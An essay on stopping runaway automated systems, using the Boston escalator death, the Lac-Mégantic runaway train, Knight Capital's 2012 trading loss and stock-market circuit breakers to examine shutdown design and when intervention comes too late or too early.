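# Stopping runaway automated systems: delayed responses, shutdown mechanisms, and when not to intervene

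## What stopping a runaway system involves

A runaway system is an automated process that keeps doing harm its operators did not intend, faster or more widely than they are correcting it. Trading programs, computer worms and AI agents have all run away, and an escalator can do so on a small scale. A stop is any act or device that halts such a system, wholly or in part. A kill switch is an emergency stop that halts the system quickly, even if this damages the system. Anyone able to stop a system must still decide whether to do so, wait, or leave it alone, and people have both intervened when they should not have and failed to intervene when they should have. Two accidents are near-extreme examples of these errors.

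Shortly before five in the morning on 27 February 2026, a 40-year-old carpenter named Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator in Davis station, on the Boston transit network. The steps caught his clothes, which tightened around his throat. The escalator has a red stop button at each end, which anyone may press. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) reconstructs the next twenty minutes from press accounts of the surveillance video. Riders passed on the adjacent staircase, and two of them pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes, and a transit employee stopped the escalator at 5:21. La Opinión's *Hombre murió atrapado en una escalera mecánica en Boston* (2026) reports that more than a dozen people passed by, one of whom watched for some seconds before turning away. McCluskey died on 9 March, after ten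 days in a coma.

Pressing that button would have had almost no downside. But at Nantes, Quebec, in 2013, people promptly shut down a locomotive, following instructions, and an hour later its train ran away as a result. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada, in *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054*, timed the events from the locomotive's recorder. At about 22:50 on 5 July, an engineer working alone parked a train of 72 tank cars, carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil, on a slope seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He shut down four of the five locomotives and left the lead one running, though it was pouring out smoke. At 23:40 someone reported a fire on it. Firefighters put the fire out with the emergency fuel cut-off and switched off the breakers in the cab, as railway instructions directed. The engine stopped at 23:58, and the train began to roll at 00:58. It reached 65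 mph and derailed near the centre of the town, where the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

The running engine had kept the train in place by powering a compressor that fed air to the locomotives' brakes. With the engine off, that air leaked away. The engineer had also set hand brakes, which need no air, on seven vehicles, but he tested them with the locomotive air brakes still on and so could not tell how weak they were. By the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's figures, holding the train on that slope took about 146,700 pounds of braking force. The hand brakes supplied 48,600 pounds, and the air brakes supplied 215,500 at first. When the train moved, the air brakes' force had fallen to 97,400 pounds, so the two together supplied 146,000. The Board's *Lac-Mégantic runaway train and derailment investigation summary* estimates that hand brakes alone would have held the train only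 if the engineer had set at least 17, and perhaps as many as 26, well above the railway's own minimum of nine.

The firefighters had stopped an engine, and "off" is a safe state for a burning engine, meaning that the halted system does no further harm and people can leave it. It was not a safe state for this train. Engineers call a system fail-safe when a loss of power, signal or operator brings it to its safe state. The locomotives' own brakes were not fail-safe, because air pressure applied them and losing the air released them. The automatic brakes on the cars are fail-safe in principle, because they engage when pressure falls in the pipe that runs the length of the train. But their valves need a fairly sudden fall, and this leak ran at about one pound per square inch per minute. When the Board later drained a test car's pipe at roughly that rate for 75 minutes, the brakes never engaged.

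The train thus had a one-hour grace period (the time a system stays safe without human action), and the firefighters and the railway's foreman left during it. The danger continued after the derailment because the front locomotives had broken away and stopped on a rising grade beyond the town. They stood there for an hour and a half during the emergency, then rolled back towards the centre and struck the other locomotives. Railway officials tightened the hand brakes at about half past three.

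A halt also needs a restart condition, which is what someone must show before the halted system may run again. This is easy to forget in the hurry of stopping the system. Perez gives an example from aviation. American regulators grounded the Boeing 787 in January 2013 after two incidents with its lithium-ion batteries, and set no date for its return. Airlines could fly it again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method, even if accident investigators had not finished.

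### Kinds of stop

The manual button is the simplest shutdown mechanism. Under ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, a single human action triggers it and it overrides every other function of the machine. But people can also press it for no reason. A false alarm, a signal to stop when nothing harmful is happening, can do harm even on an escalator, because an abrupt halt can pitch riders forward. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority kept quiet about its escalator buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after caught clothing strangled a rider. Boston advertised its buttons after McCluskey's death. When the same escalator caught a second rider in July 2026, the person ahead of her pressed the button, according to WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026). Perez puts the delay at about two minutes, and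 the rider's hand was injured. One rescue is weak evidence that the publicity worked, particularly since video of the earlier death had been in the news since May. People on the same network had been pressing buttons anyway. The City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026) records that in June passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped someone by the clothing, and the person was unhurt.

Nobody can see the pressure inside a reactor vessel, so chemical plants rely on sensors. When a pressure or temperature reading crosses a set limit, the control logic closes valves and shuts the plant down. This automatic trip is a pre-committed stop. Engineers decide in advance what it does and what its trigger is (the evidence or measured threshold that sets off a stop or obliges someone to order one), so that nobody has to decide during an emergency. In the usual design, a loss of power or signal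 also sets it off. One weakness is that it responds only to what it measures, as the slow leak at Nantes showed. Another is that it runs on software, which attackers can reach. In 2017 investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had built it to reprogram the safety controllers, and it was discovered only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

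A dead-man's switch lets a system run only while a signal keeps arriving, and stops it when the signal stops. Railway rule books used this principle long before electronics. Under the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules, a driver who ran over a warning detonator and then saw no further signal had to treat the absence of a signal as danger. The modern device in a locomotive cab sounds an alarm, then brakes the train, if the engineer neither works the controls nor resets the device in time. Cutting the electricity usually brakes the train too. The lead locomotive at Nantes had such a device, but it was wired directly to the battery, so it stayed powered and did nothing when the firefighters opened the breakers. Had it worked, it would have applied the brakes on every car in the train. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada tested eight of the railway's locomotives and found that opening the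 breakers did not apply any brakes on five of them. No rule required it to, so shop inspections did not have to check for this.

Some systems cannot safely be stopped all at once. A refinery holds material that is hot, under pressure or halfway through a reaction, and an operator who cuts the power or shuts a valve without accounting for this can cause the release the shutdown was supposed to prevent. Such plants need a sequenced shutdown, in which trained operators and automatic systems bring the process down in a fixed order. Under American workplace law, a court that halts an operation because of imminent danger must still allow the people needed to end it "in a safe and orderly manner" to stay.

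IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Category 0 is an uncontrolled stop, in which the machine loses power immediately. Category 1 is a controlled stop in which the machine keeps its power until it has come to rest. Category 2 is a controlled stop after which the power stays on, which suits a machine that must hold its position. Which one is safe depends on what the power was doing. A motor that only drives a saw can safely lose power at any moment, but a motor that is holding up a load with no separate brake cannot. Escalators involve a milder version of the choice, between an ordinary "glide stop" that slows the steps gently and an emergency stop that does not. The standard does not cover freight trains, but the firefighters at Nantes in effect made a category 0 stop on a machine whose power was holding a load.

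### Four questions about any stop

Perez argues that most of the difficulty in stopping a system lies in the arrangements around the stopping device, and that talk of a "kill switch" makes it sound as if the right device were enough. He reduces these arrangements to four questions: what people are able to stop (technical affordances), who may stop it (interruption authority), what evidence justifies stopping it (epistemic triggers), and whose knowledge counts (epistemic standing). The first question includes how fast the stop works and what damage it causes. Perez wrote with AI agents in mind and applies the questions to AI incidents and AI laws, but they fit older machines at least as well.

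Anyone may stop an escalator by pressing one button. A trapped person is reason enough to press it, and recognising one takes no expertise. At Nantes, the firefighters also seemed at the time to have the means, authority and reason to stop the locomotive's engine. They could shut it down, they had the railway's instructions, and there was a fire. The arrangement failed on expertise. The railway tried and failed to reach an employee who understood locomotives, then sent a track foreman who did not. The engineer who had parked the train was off duty at a hotel. But the traffic controller who discussed the train with the firefighters and the foreman was a qualified locomotive engineer and had secured trains at Nantes before. Somebody in that conversation probably knew enough to ask what was holding the train with the engine off.

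In other cases, the person who sees the danger lacks the authority to act on it. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California made refineries give every employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge of the unit the authority to order one. On the London Underground, a passenger's authority depends on where the train is. Pulling the alarm at a platform stops the train, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides whether to stop there or carry on to the next platform, where it is much easier to get people out than in a tunnel. At Holland Park station in 2013, smoke from an electrical fault filled a carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but the passengers saw no response and nobody told them it had been heard. They could not open the doors, and about thirteen of them, including some children,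 climbed out onto the track.

### Not noticing, hesitating and deciding to leave it

At Davis station, the answers to all four of Perez's questions were about as good as they could be, and the escalator still ran for more than twenty minutes. The questions cover the means and the rules, but not what the people near the button were thinking. That is hard to judge from outside, because the machine keeps running whether they failed to notice the danger, noticed it and hesitated, or decided not to intervene.

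Noticing a problem takes more than an alarm, because operators also have to recognize what is wrong. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, high-pressure alarms began sounding at 2:51 one morning in November 2014. Control-room staff attributed them to water collecting in a vent pipe, a familiar, long-standing problem. The actual cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. Safety engineers often look at detection delay, the time between the start of a harmful process and the alarm, but this doesn't include the time operators take to understand the alarm.

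The two riders who pulled at McCluskey had certainly noticed him. It is not known why they did not press the button. They may not have known it was there, or may have thought that only staff should stop a public escalator. His family blamed both the transit authority and the people who walked past. Perez cites a study of street-camera footage in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. This is only weak evidence against general indifference here, because a quarrel in the street is not much like a man lying on an escalator at five in the morning.

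Nantes also provides an example of deliberate non-intervention, from earlier the same night. The engineer told a controller in Bangor, Maine, about the smoke. They expected it to settle and agreed to leave the locomotive until morning. The taxi driver who came to collect the engineer had oil landing on his windscreen, and asked whether it was right to leave the locomotive in that condition. The engineer replied that the company knew and had agreed. The decision had a reason and a set time for review, but it was a poor one, and it broke the railway's safety rule, which was to shut down an engine that gave off abnormal smoke. But obeying the rule would have started the same air leak about an hour sooner, so someone would also have needed to set more hand brakes or start another engine to hold the train.

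Airline pilots are harder to classify. When an aircraft comes in to land outside the limits for a safe landing, the rules call for a go-around, but crews perform one in only about 3 per cent of these unstable approaches. Some crews presumably judge that they can land safely, and others are too busy flying the approach to reconsider it. The percentage does not show how many crews are in each group, and the two groups need different remedies. Aviation has responded with automated warnings that pilots find hard to ignore, which should help a crew that has not taken in its situation or cannot bring itself to act. A crew that has weighed the risk and chosen to land may hear the warning and carry on. In that case, other people can examine the crew's reason and check whether it was a good one.

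## Knight Capital, 2012, and forty-five minutes without an automatic stop

On the morning of 1 August 2012, staff at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, noticed within minutes that something was wrong with their trading. They left the faulty system connected to the market while they looked for the cause. In about 45 minutes, it made trades that cost the firm over $460 million.

The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC wrote the order to establish which rules the firm had broken, and an engineer's commentary, Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), warns against reading it as an accident investigation. The order covers what Knight's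 staff failed to do, but not why their actions made sense to them at the time. American air crashes have an independent investigator but trading accidents do not, so the public record describes the software much better than it describes the people.

### An old function on the eighth server

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS order router took in customers' "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges until each parent order was filled. The New York Stock Exchange was launching a programme for small investors' orders on 1 August, and Knight had written new router code so that its customers could take part.

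The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. To activate the new code, Knight's programmers reused an order flag that had once activated Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the router's code without retesting Power Peg, which could no longer stop automatically after the move.

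Technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time. One technician missed the last of the eight servers, and Knight did not require a second technician to check the work. On that server, the flag still switched on Power Peg.

KOR Trading (2012), a consultancy, blamed haste because the SEC had approved the exchange's programme only 19 business days before the launch. But exchange officials told Gandel (2012, *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*) that the details had been public since the previous October and that Knight had tested the system successfully. Knight's rivals had the same deadline and do not appear to have had similar trouble.

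Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. The SEC considered them a chance to fix the fault in time. That is easier to see in hindsight, because the emails referred to a function Knight had abandoned nine years earlier, and the word "disabled" could well have sounded reassuring.

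When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the fills but did not pass this information to the router. A total of 212 customer orders triggered Power Peg. The router sent more than 4 million orders in response, according to the law firm WilmerHale's summary, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The SEC counted more than 4 million completed trades, covering about 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 trades for each customer order, or nearly 1,500 a second.

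By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, meaning that it did not own those shares and would have to buy them back.

### Looking for the fault while the router ran

At the opening, senior staff saw positions building up in an internal account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer order. The account held positions from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise any alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, quotes the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive as saying that the exchange also contacted Knight "within minutes" of the opening. Knight's staff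 therefore knew early on that something was badly wrong, but not what it was. They did not need to find the cause before disconnecting the router, only before repairing it.

Traders at other firms were baffled, because executives at trading firms usually have a simple command that halts all trading. It is not publicly known whether Knight had one for this router, who could have used it, or whether anyone suggested using it. The SEC found that Knight had no supervisory procedures for such an incident and relied mainly on its technology team. The team had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. In Perez's terms, nobody had settled who had the authority to interrupt the router or what evidence would justify it.

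Staff may have been reluctant to interrupt genuine customer orders, especially as most of the servers were working. But stopping SMARS would have done fairly little harm, because it handled only about one per cent of American share trading and customers could go elsewhere. Several large brokerages did stop sending Knight their orders after the accident, and two came back within days.

During the 45 minutes, staff tried to repair the router by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. The code had gone live that morning, and undoing a recent change is a common first response to a software fault. But those servers needed the new code to handle the flag correctly. Once it was gone, flagged customer orders triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

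Staff based the repair on a wrong theory about the fault, and the mistake lost Knight money because the router was still trading. If they had disconnected the router first, the mistake would only have delayed the fix. Waiting for a diagnosis makes more sense when the harm is slow or stopping is expensive, and neither was true here.

### Ten million dollars a minute, on average

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages $10.2 million a minute. At that rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. The loss would probably have been much smaller, because the trading started slowly.

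Silver-Greenberg and colleagues compared trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange that morning with the average for the previous week. Volume was 12 per cent higher in the first minute, 116 per cent higher by the third, and about six times the average at 9:58. It then fell sharply and was nearly normal by 10:15. These figures include everybody's trades, so they are only a rough guide to Knight's, but they suggest that its heaviest trading came long after the exchange had contacted it. The failed repair may explain part of the rise, but the SEC did not say when the repair took place.

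The cost of selling unwanted shares also grows faster than the number of shares, because a seller with more to sell usually has to accept a worse price on all of them. Suppose Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, and the percentage it lost on them rose in proportion to their size. Its total loss would then grow with the square of the time. Knight would have lost about $6 million if it had stopped after five minutes and about $115 million if it had stopped halfway through. The last minute alone would have added about $20 million. These numbers are only illustrative, because the real trading was not steady. Still, an early stop would probably have saved much more than the average loss per minute suggests.

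Knight still held the shares when the router stopped, so it did not yet know how much it had lost. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy the portfolio at a discount, and Knight first estimated the loss at $440 million. *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012) gives the final figure as $461.1 million, about 7 per cent of the value of the unwanted positions. Knight also took a $143 million charge for damage to its brand and competitive position. The trading loss exceeded the firm's revenue for the previous quarter, and a group of investors had to rescue the firm.

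### The limits Knight lacked

The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check on the orders leaving the router. Comparing them with the orders entering it would have exposed the fault. The firm also had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally.

Knight also had no limit on its total exposure that would automatically block further orders. The account where the unwanted positions collected had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the final positions were more than 3,000 times that limit. At that morning's average pace, Knight would have passed $2 million in less than a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds. Because the positions built up slowly at first, reaching either amount would have taken somewhat longer in practice.

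One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits. The firm had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems had similar weaknesses.

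Kitchen Soap objects that outsiders can always find a missing precaution after an accident, and that plenty of firms with the same gaps never have an accident. This is a good reason not to judge the technician harshly. It is less persuasive against exposure limits, because a limit works even if nobody foresaw the particular error, and such errors were common. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed people across the industry after the accident, and two thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange interviewed had experienced at least one errant algorithm, according to IR Impact's *Out-of-control algorithms ‘more common than anticipated,’ says Chicago Fed study* (2012).

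### Rule 15c3-5 and the exchanges' kill switches

American law already required Knight to have such limits. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to start complying in July 2011. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have safeguards that block orders that would take the firm or a customer past a preset credit or capital limit, as well as orders that look wrong because of their price, size or duplication. With limited exceptions, the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) requires the broker to keep "direct and exclusive control" of these safeguards. The chief executive must certify every year that the safeguards comply with the rule.

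The rule thus requires a pre-committed stop but lets the broker choose the limit. KOR Trading argued that the rule should have prevented the accident or made it much smaller, and criticised it for being vague about how much capital a firm should be able to commit. Knight's own compliance review had concluded that the firm satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. Badly chosen limits have remained a problem. *Market Access*, published by FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists inappropriate capital thresholds among the failings FINRA's examiners have found.

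After the accident, a group of exchanges, brokers and investment firms wrote to the SEC proposing a second stop outside the broker's control (Industry Working Group, 2012). Each exchange would add up the size of a firm's net position in every stock, whether long or short. A firm that was $600 long in one stock and $400 short in another would have an exposure of $1,000. By this measure, Knight's exposure across all markets reached about $6.65 billion. The exchange would warn a firm approaching its limit, and the firm could ask for a higher one if it had a good reason. If the firm breached the limit, the exchange would shut down its trading session. The firm could resume trading only after an authorised person there gave spoken confirmation and the exchange accepted it.

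Such an exchange switch stops trading when a firm's positions reach a limit, unless someone at the firm has acted to raise that limit. At Knight, trading continued until someone stopped it. The halts that already existed responded to prices, and the Industry Working Group explained that prices had not moved far enough for those halts to prevent the harm, or for the exchanges to cancel the trades afterwards. The SEC nevertheless counted 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10 per cent and Knight accounted for over half the trading.

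The main objection was the risk of false alarms. At an SEC meeting in October 2012, the agency's chair asked whether a "blunter but simpler" switch would be better. Industry participants preferred several thresholds and wanted time to explain themselves before a shut-off, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the trade association SIFMA. In Institutional Investor's *Kill Switches Come to Life*, an analyst compared using the switch to pulling the handbrake on a highway. Traders feared that one shut-off could set off others and leave the market without enough buyers and sellers. That risk is serious, but delay is a serious risk too. At Knight's average rate, ten minutes of explanation would have cost over $100 million. Setting limits for each trading session reduces the conflict between these risks, because an exchange can cut off one faulty connection without halting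 the rest of the firm's business.

The exchanges Direct Edge and Bats introduced automatic and manual kill switches in late 2012 (Flanagan, 2012, *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*). A year into the effort, FINRA and the stock exchanges were still trying to agree on a common design.

A well-set switch would probably have cut Knight's loss to a small fraction, and it would have worked even if the firm's own controls had failed. But each exchange sees only the trades made there, so a firm trading on many exchanges can build up a large total position before reaching the limit on any of them. Critics quoted by Flanagan also expected exchanges to set the limits too high for the switches ever to operate.

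A limit on net positions also misses losses from trades that cancel out. The data firm Nanex studied that morning's trading in one stock, Exelon, and concluded that Knight's program was buying at the higher quoted price and selling at the lower one about 40 times a second, according to International Business Times' *What follows should strike you as crazy*. A firm that buys 100 shares and immediately sells them has no net position, so it could lose money this way all day without reaching the limit. A cap on the number of orders in a given period would catch this, and FindKnowDo's *Chicago Fed Letter* lists such caps among the Chicago Fed's suggestions.

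An exchange switch would not have put the new code on the eighth server or made anyone read the emails. Knight would also still have had to sell the shares it held when the switch cut it off, but it would have held fewer, and selling them would have cost much less.

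## Stock-market circuit breakers and the case for fixing a stop in advance

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, regardless of who is selling or why, once prices have moved by an amount that the exchanges fixed in advance. The switches that exchanges proposed after Knight Capital's accident would cut off only a single firm. American markets adopted circuit breakers in 1988 and have since rewritten the triggers, once because a halt came too early and once because no halt came.

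### How the American breaker works

NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) sets out when a fall in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, stops trading. A computer compares the index with its previous close every second from 9:30 a.m. If the index falls 7 per cent (Level 1) or 13 per cent (Level 2) before 3:25 p.m., all trading in shares and share options halts for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20 per cent (Level 3) at any time closes the market for the rest of the day. Levels 1 and 2 can each operate only once a day, so if the index falls 7 per cent below the previous close again after a Level 1 halt, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13 per cent.

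During a halt, traders can enter and cancel many kinds of order, but nothing trades. After a minimum wait, the exchange holds a reopening auction in each share to match the waiting orders at a single price. Trading resumes once the auction produces a workable price. On two of the NYSE's sister exchanges, a computer must find that price within a permitted range. If it cannot, it widens the range and tries again five minutes later.

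The idea came out of the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 companies, fell 22.6 per cent. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady found that parts of the market had seized up even without planned halts. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, quotes the task force's conclusion that markets should design coordinated halts beforehand or they would face "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

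### Binding oneself beforehand

Besides Brady's argument about coordination, another argument for fixing a stop in advance is that the person who would otherwise have to order it may keep putting it off. An exchange official watching the market fall 7 per cent can always find reasons to wait. Prices may recover in a few minutes, a halt may frighten people further, and customers will complain immediately about a halt but may never blame anyone for failing to order one. These reasons still apply at 8 per cent and at 9. A month earlier, the same official might well have chosen 7 per cent as the place to stop and would have regarded these reasons as excuses.

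The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), showed that people can gain by giving up options, as long as others can see that they have done so. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, which makes its threat to fight believable. Schelling later applied the idea to a single person at two different times, such as a smoker trying to quit who asks friends to refuse any later request for a cigarette. The philosopher Jon Elster named *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) after Homer's example of this. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any order to untie him. He needed the crew to refuse him because a promise to stop is much weaker if the person who made it can also release himself from it.

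*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) shows that people can need a rule fixed in advance even if, unlike Ulysses, they expect to keep their judgement. In one of its examples, a government that does not want houses on a flood plain announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once people have built there, protecting them is the government's best remaining choice. Builders can foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up with the houses it did not want even though it acted sensibly at every step. An exchange that decides each case on its merits has a similar problem. If trading firms expect it to listen to explanations before cutting them off, they have less reason to set careful limits of their own.

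### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

According to the official investigation, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and soon began selling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch, according to MacKenzie in *The Five-Second Pause*, their algorithms traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 on balance. Because the program based its sales on volume, this trading would have made it sell faster.

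By 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the market had fallen to less than 1 per cent of their level that morning. CME's software, which checks for falls that are about to set off a cascade of automatic sell orders, paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. The price steadied and soon began to rise.

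MacKenzie, a sociologist who studies financial markets, writes that the pause "worked". CME Group (2010) also credits it with the recovery, though CME was praising its own product. The Institute for Financial Markets (2011) notes that it came at the day's low. The timing alone is weak evidence, because a stop that responds only to extreme falls will often come near the bottom even if it has no effect. A better reason to think the pause helped is that the market had nearly run out of buy orders, and the pause gave new ones time to arrive. The pause did not halt the selling program, which ran until 2:51 according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. By then it was selling into a rising market.

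The share market had no such pause. Its circuit breaker was first triggered by a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which fell about 9, and that trigger did not apply after 2:30 anyway. Instead, trading firms stopped one by one, many because their automated systems shut off and others because staff pressed red stop buttons on their screens. Some feared that they had missed news of a catastrophe, and others suspected faulty data. Stopping was reasonable for each firm, but it removed so many orders that some shares had almost no buyers. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which had been trading at about $40.50, sold for one cent. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. This was close to what Brady had warned about, with many private, uncoordinated stops in place of a public one.

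### China's four-day breaker, January 2016

Chinese authorities proposed a circuit breaker in September 2015, after Shanghai's main index had fallen more than 40 per cent that summer, according to Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?*. A 5 per cent move in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, would halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 per cent move would end it for the day.

China's circuit breaker came into use on Monday 4 January 2016 and halted the market twice that day. After the first halt, prices took seven minutes to go from a 5 per cent loss to a 7 per cent loss, and trading volume rose to its highest of the day. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) describes investors scrambling to sell before the full-day closure locked them in. On Thursday the fall after the first halt took one minute, according to DW. The World Economic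 Forum's *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016) reports that the market was open for 14 minutes that day.

The regulator suspended the breaker that evening. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said that its negative effect had outweighed its positive one (Fortune, *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout*, 2016). The next day the index dipped and then rose to a gain of about 2 per cent (Jackson, *China reverses course on circuit-breaker mechanism, highlighting continued financial policy uncertainty*, 2016). One day's rebound is weak evidence about what caused the slump, and Chinese shares were under pressure for other reasons that month.

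A very similar design had already gone wrong in New York. The 1988 rules set the triggers as fixed numbers of Dow points, which became smaller percentages as the index rose. The exchanges raised the triggers in January 1997, but not by enough. On 27 October that year, a fall of only 4.5 per cent halted trading for 30 minutes. The market reopened at 3:06 p.m., reached the second trigger, at about 7 per cent, within 24 minutes, and closed for the day. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group records the common view that the triggers were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of an early close may have added to the selling. The next year, the exchanges switched to percentage triggers of 10, 20 and 30. Analysts also criticised China's triggers in 2016 as too low and too close together.

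### The magnet effect

Elster's Ulysses bound only himself, but Elster acknowledged in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) that many political rules that look like self-binding really bind other people. A circuit breaker does both, because it takes a decision away from officials and stops traders from trading. Traders know the rule and can plan around it, which leads to the main objection to circuit breakers, the magnet effect, in which people rush to sell as a halt approaches and so bring it on.

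Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). In his model, traders who can choose when to trade bring their trades forward if they expect a halt. This bunches orders together, which moves the price further and makes the halt more likely. A fund in Shanghai that planned to sell in the afternoon, for example, would have had good reason to sell immediately once the index was down 6 per cent. Subrahmanyam also found that if a second market stays open, trading tends to move there when prices are volatile, which is a reason to halt shares, options and futures together.

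*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a fuller model in which prices become much more volatile and trading activity jumps near the trigger, and reports that market data support it. According to a version of the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a halt harms welfare more if people are mainly trading to share risk, and can improve it if they are mainly speculating irrationally.

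The case for breakers starts from the same fear of being the last to sell. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) compares some crashes to bank runs, in which depositors withdraw because they expect others to do so. A pause can help if it gives depositors time to see that the bank is sound, but it does little when the bad news is true. No news explained the crash of May 2010, so a pause had a good chance of working. A halt that threatens to lock sellers in until the next day, as China's did, gives them a new reason to sell before it begins.

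Studies of real markets have not settled the matter. Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, found that the 2016 halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed its adjustment to a new price. Evidence is also mixed on a related device, the daily limit on how far a single share's price may move. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports that such limits calmed trading in China.

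The magnet effect also requires traders to believe that the halt will happen, so the credibility that Schelling valued makes it worse. But it occurs only when sellers can anticipate the halt. Knight Capital's faulty router could not have sped up its orders to beat a limit, so the magnet effect is a weak objection to limits on a single malfunctioning program.

### Four halts in March 2020

In the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the American circuit breaker halted trading for the first time since 1997. The exchanges had adopted new triggers in 2012, at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent, because the Flash Crash had been too small to set off the old ones. The S&P 500 reached the 7 per cent trigger on four days but never the 13 per cent one.

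| Date | Halt began | Day's low | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm. Every share in the index reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and prices then fluctuated less from second to second. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, published by the World Federation of Exchanges, reaches a similar conclusion. Both bodies represent exchanges, which designed and ran these halts. Three of the halts also came within six minutes of the opening, and the Working Group says that the first 15 minutes of the day are often the most volatile, so trading would probably have become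 somewhat calmer anyway. Hui Chen, who co-wrote *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, asked in an interview with MIT Sloan whether it had been necessary to pause so often during "a major fundamental shock".

The Working Group also saw no sign of a magnet effect. After each halt the index fell further but stopped short of 13 per cent, at levels with no obvious connection to either trigger. This is fair evidence against a strong pull towards the second trigger, but much weaker evidence about the first, because on three of the days the selling had built up overnight and the index had hardly any time to approach 7 per cent during normal trading. Traders also had less reason to fear the second trigger than China's, since it would have closed the market for only 15 minutes. Nobody has seen how traders behave as the index nears 20 per cent, and the Working Group drew no conclusion about this.

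### Choosing the triggers, the length and the restart

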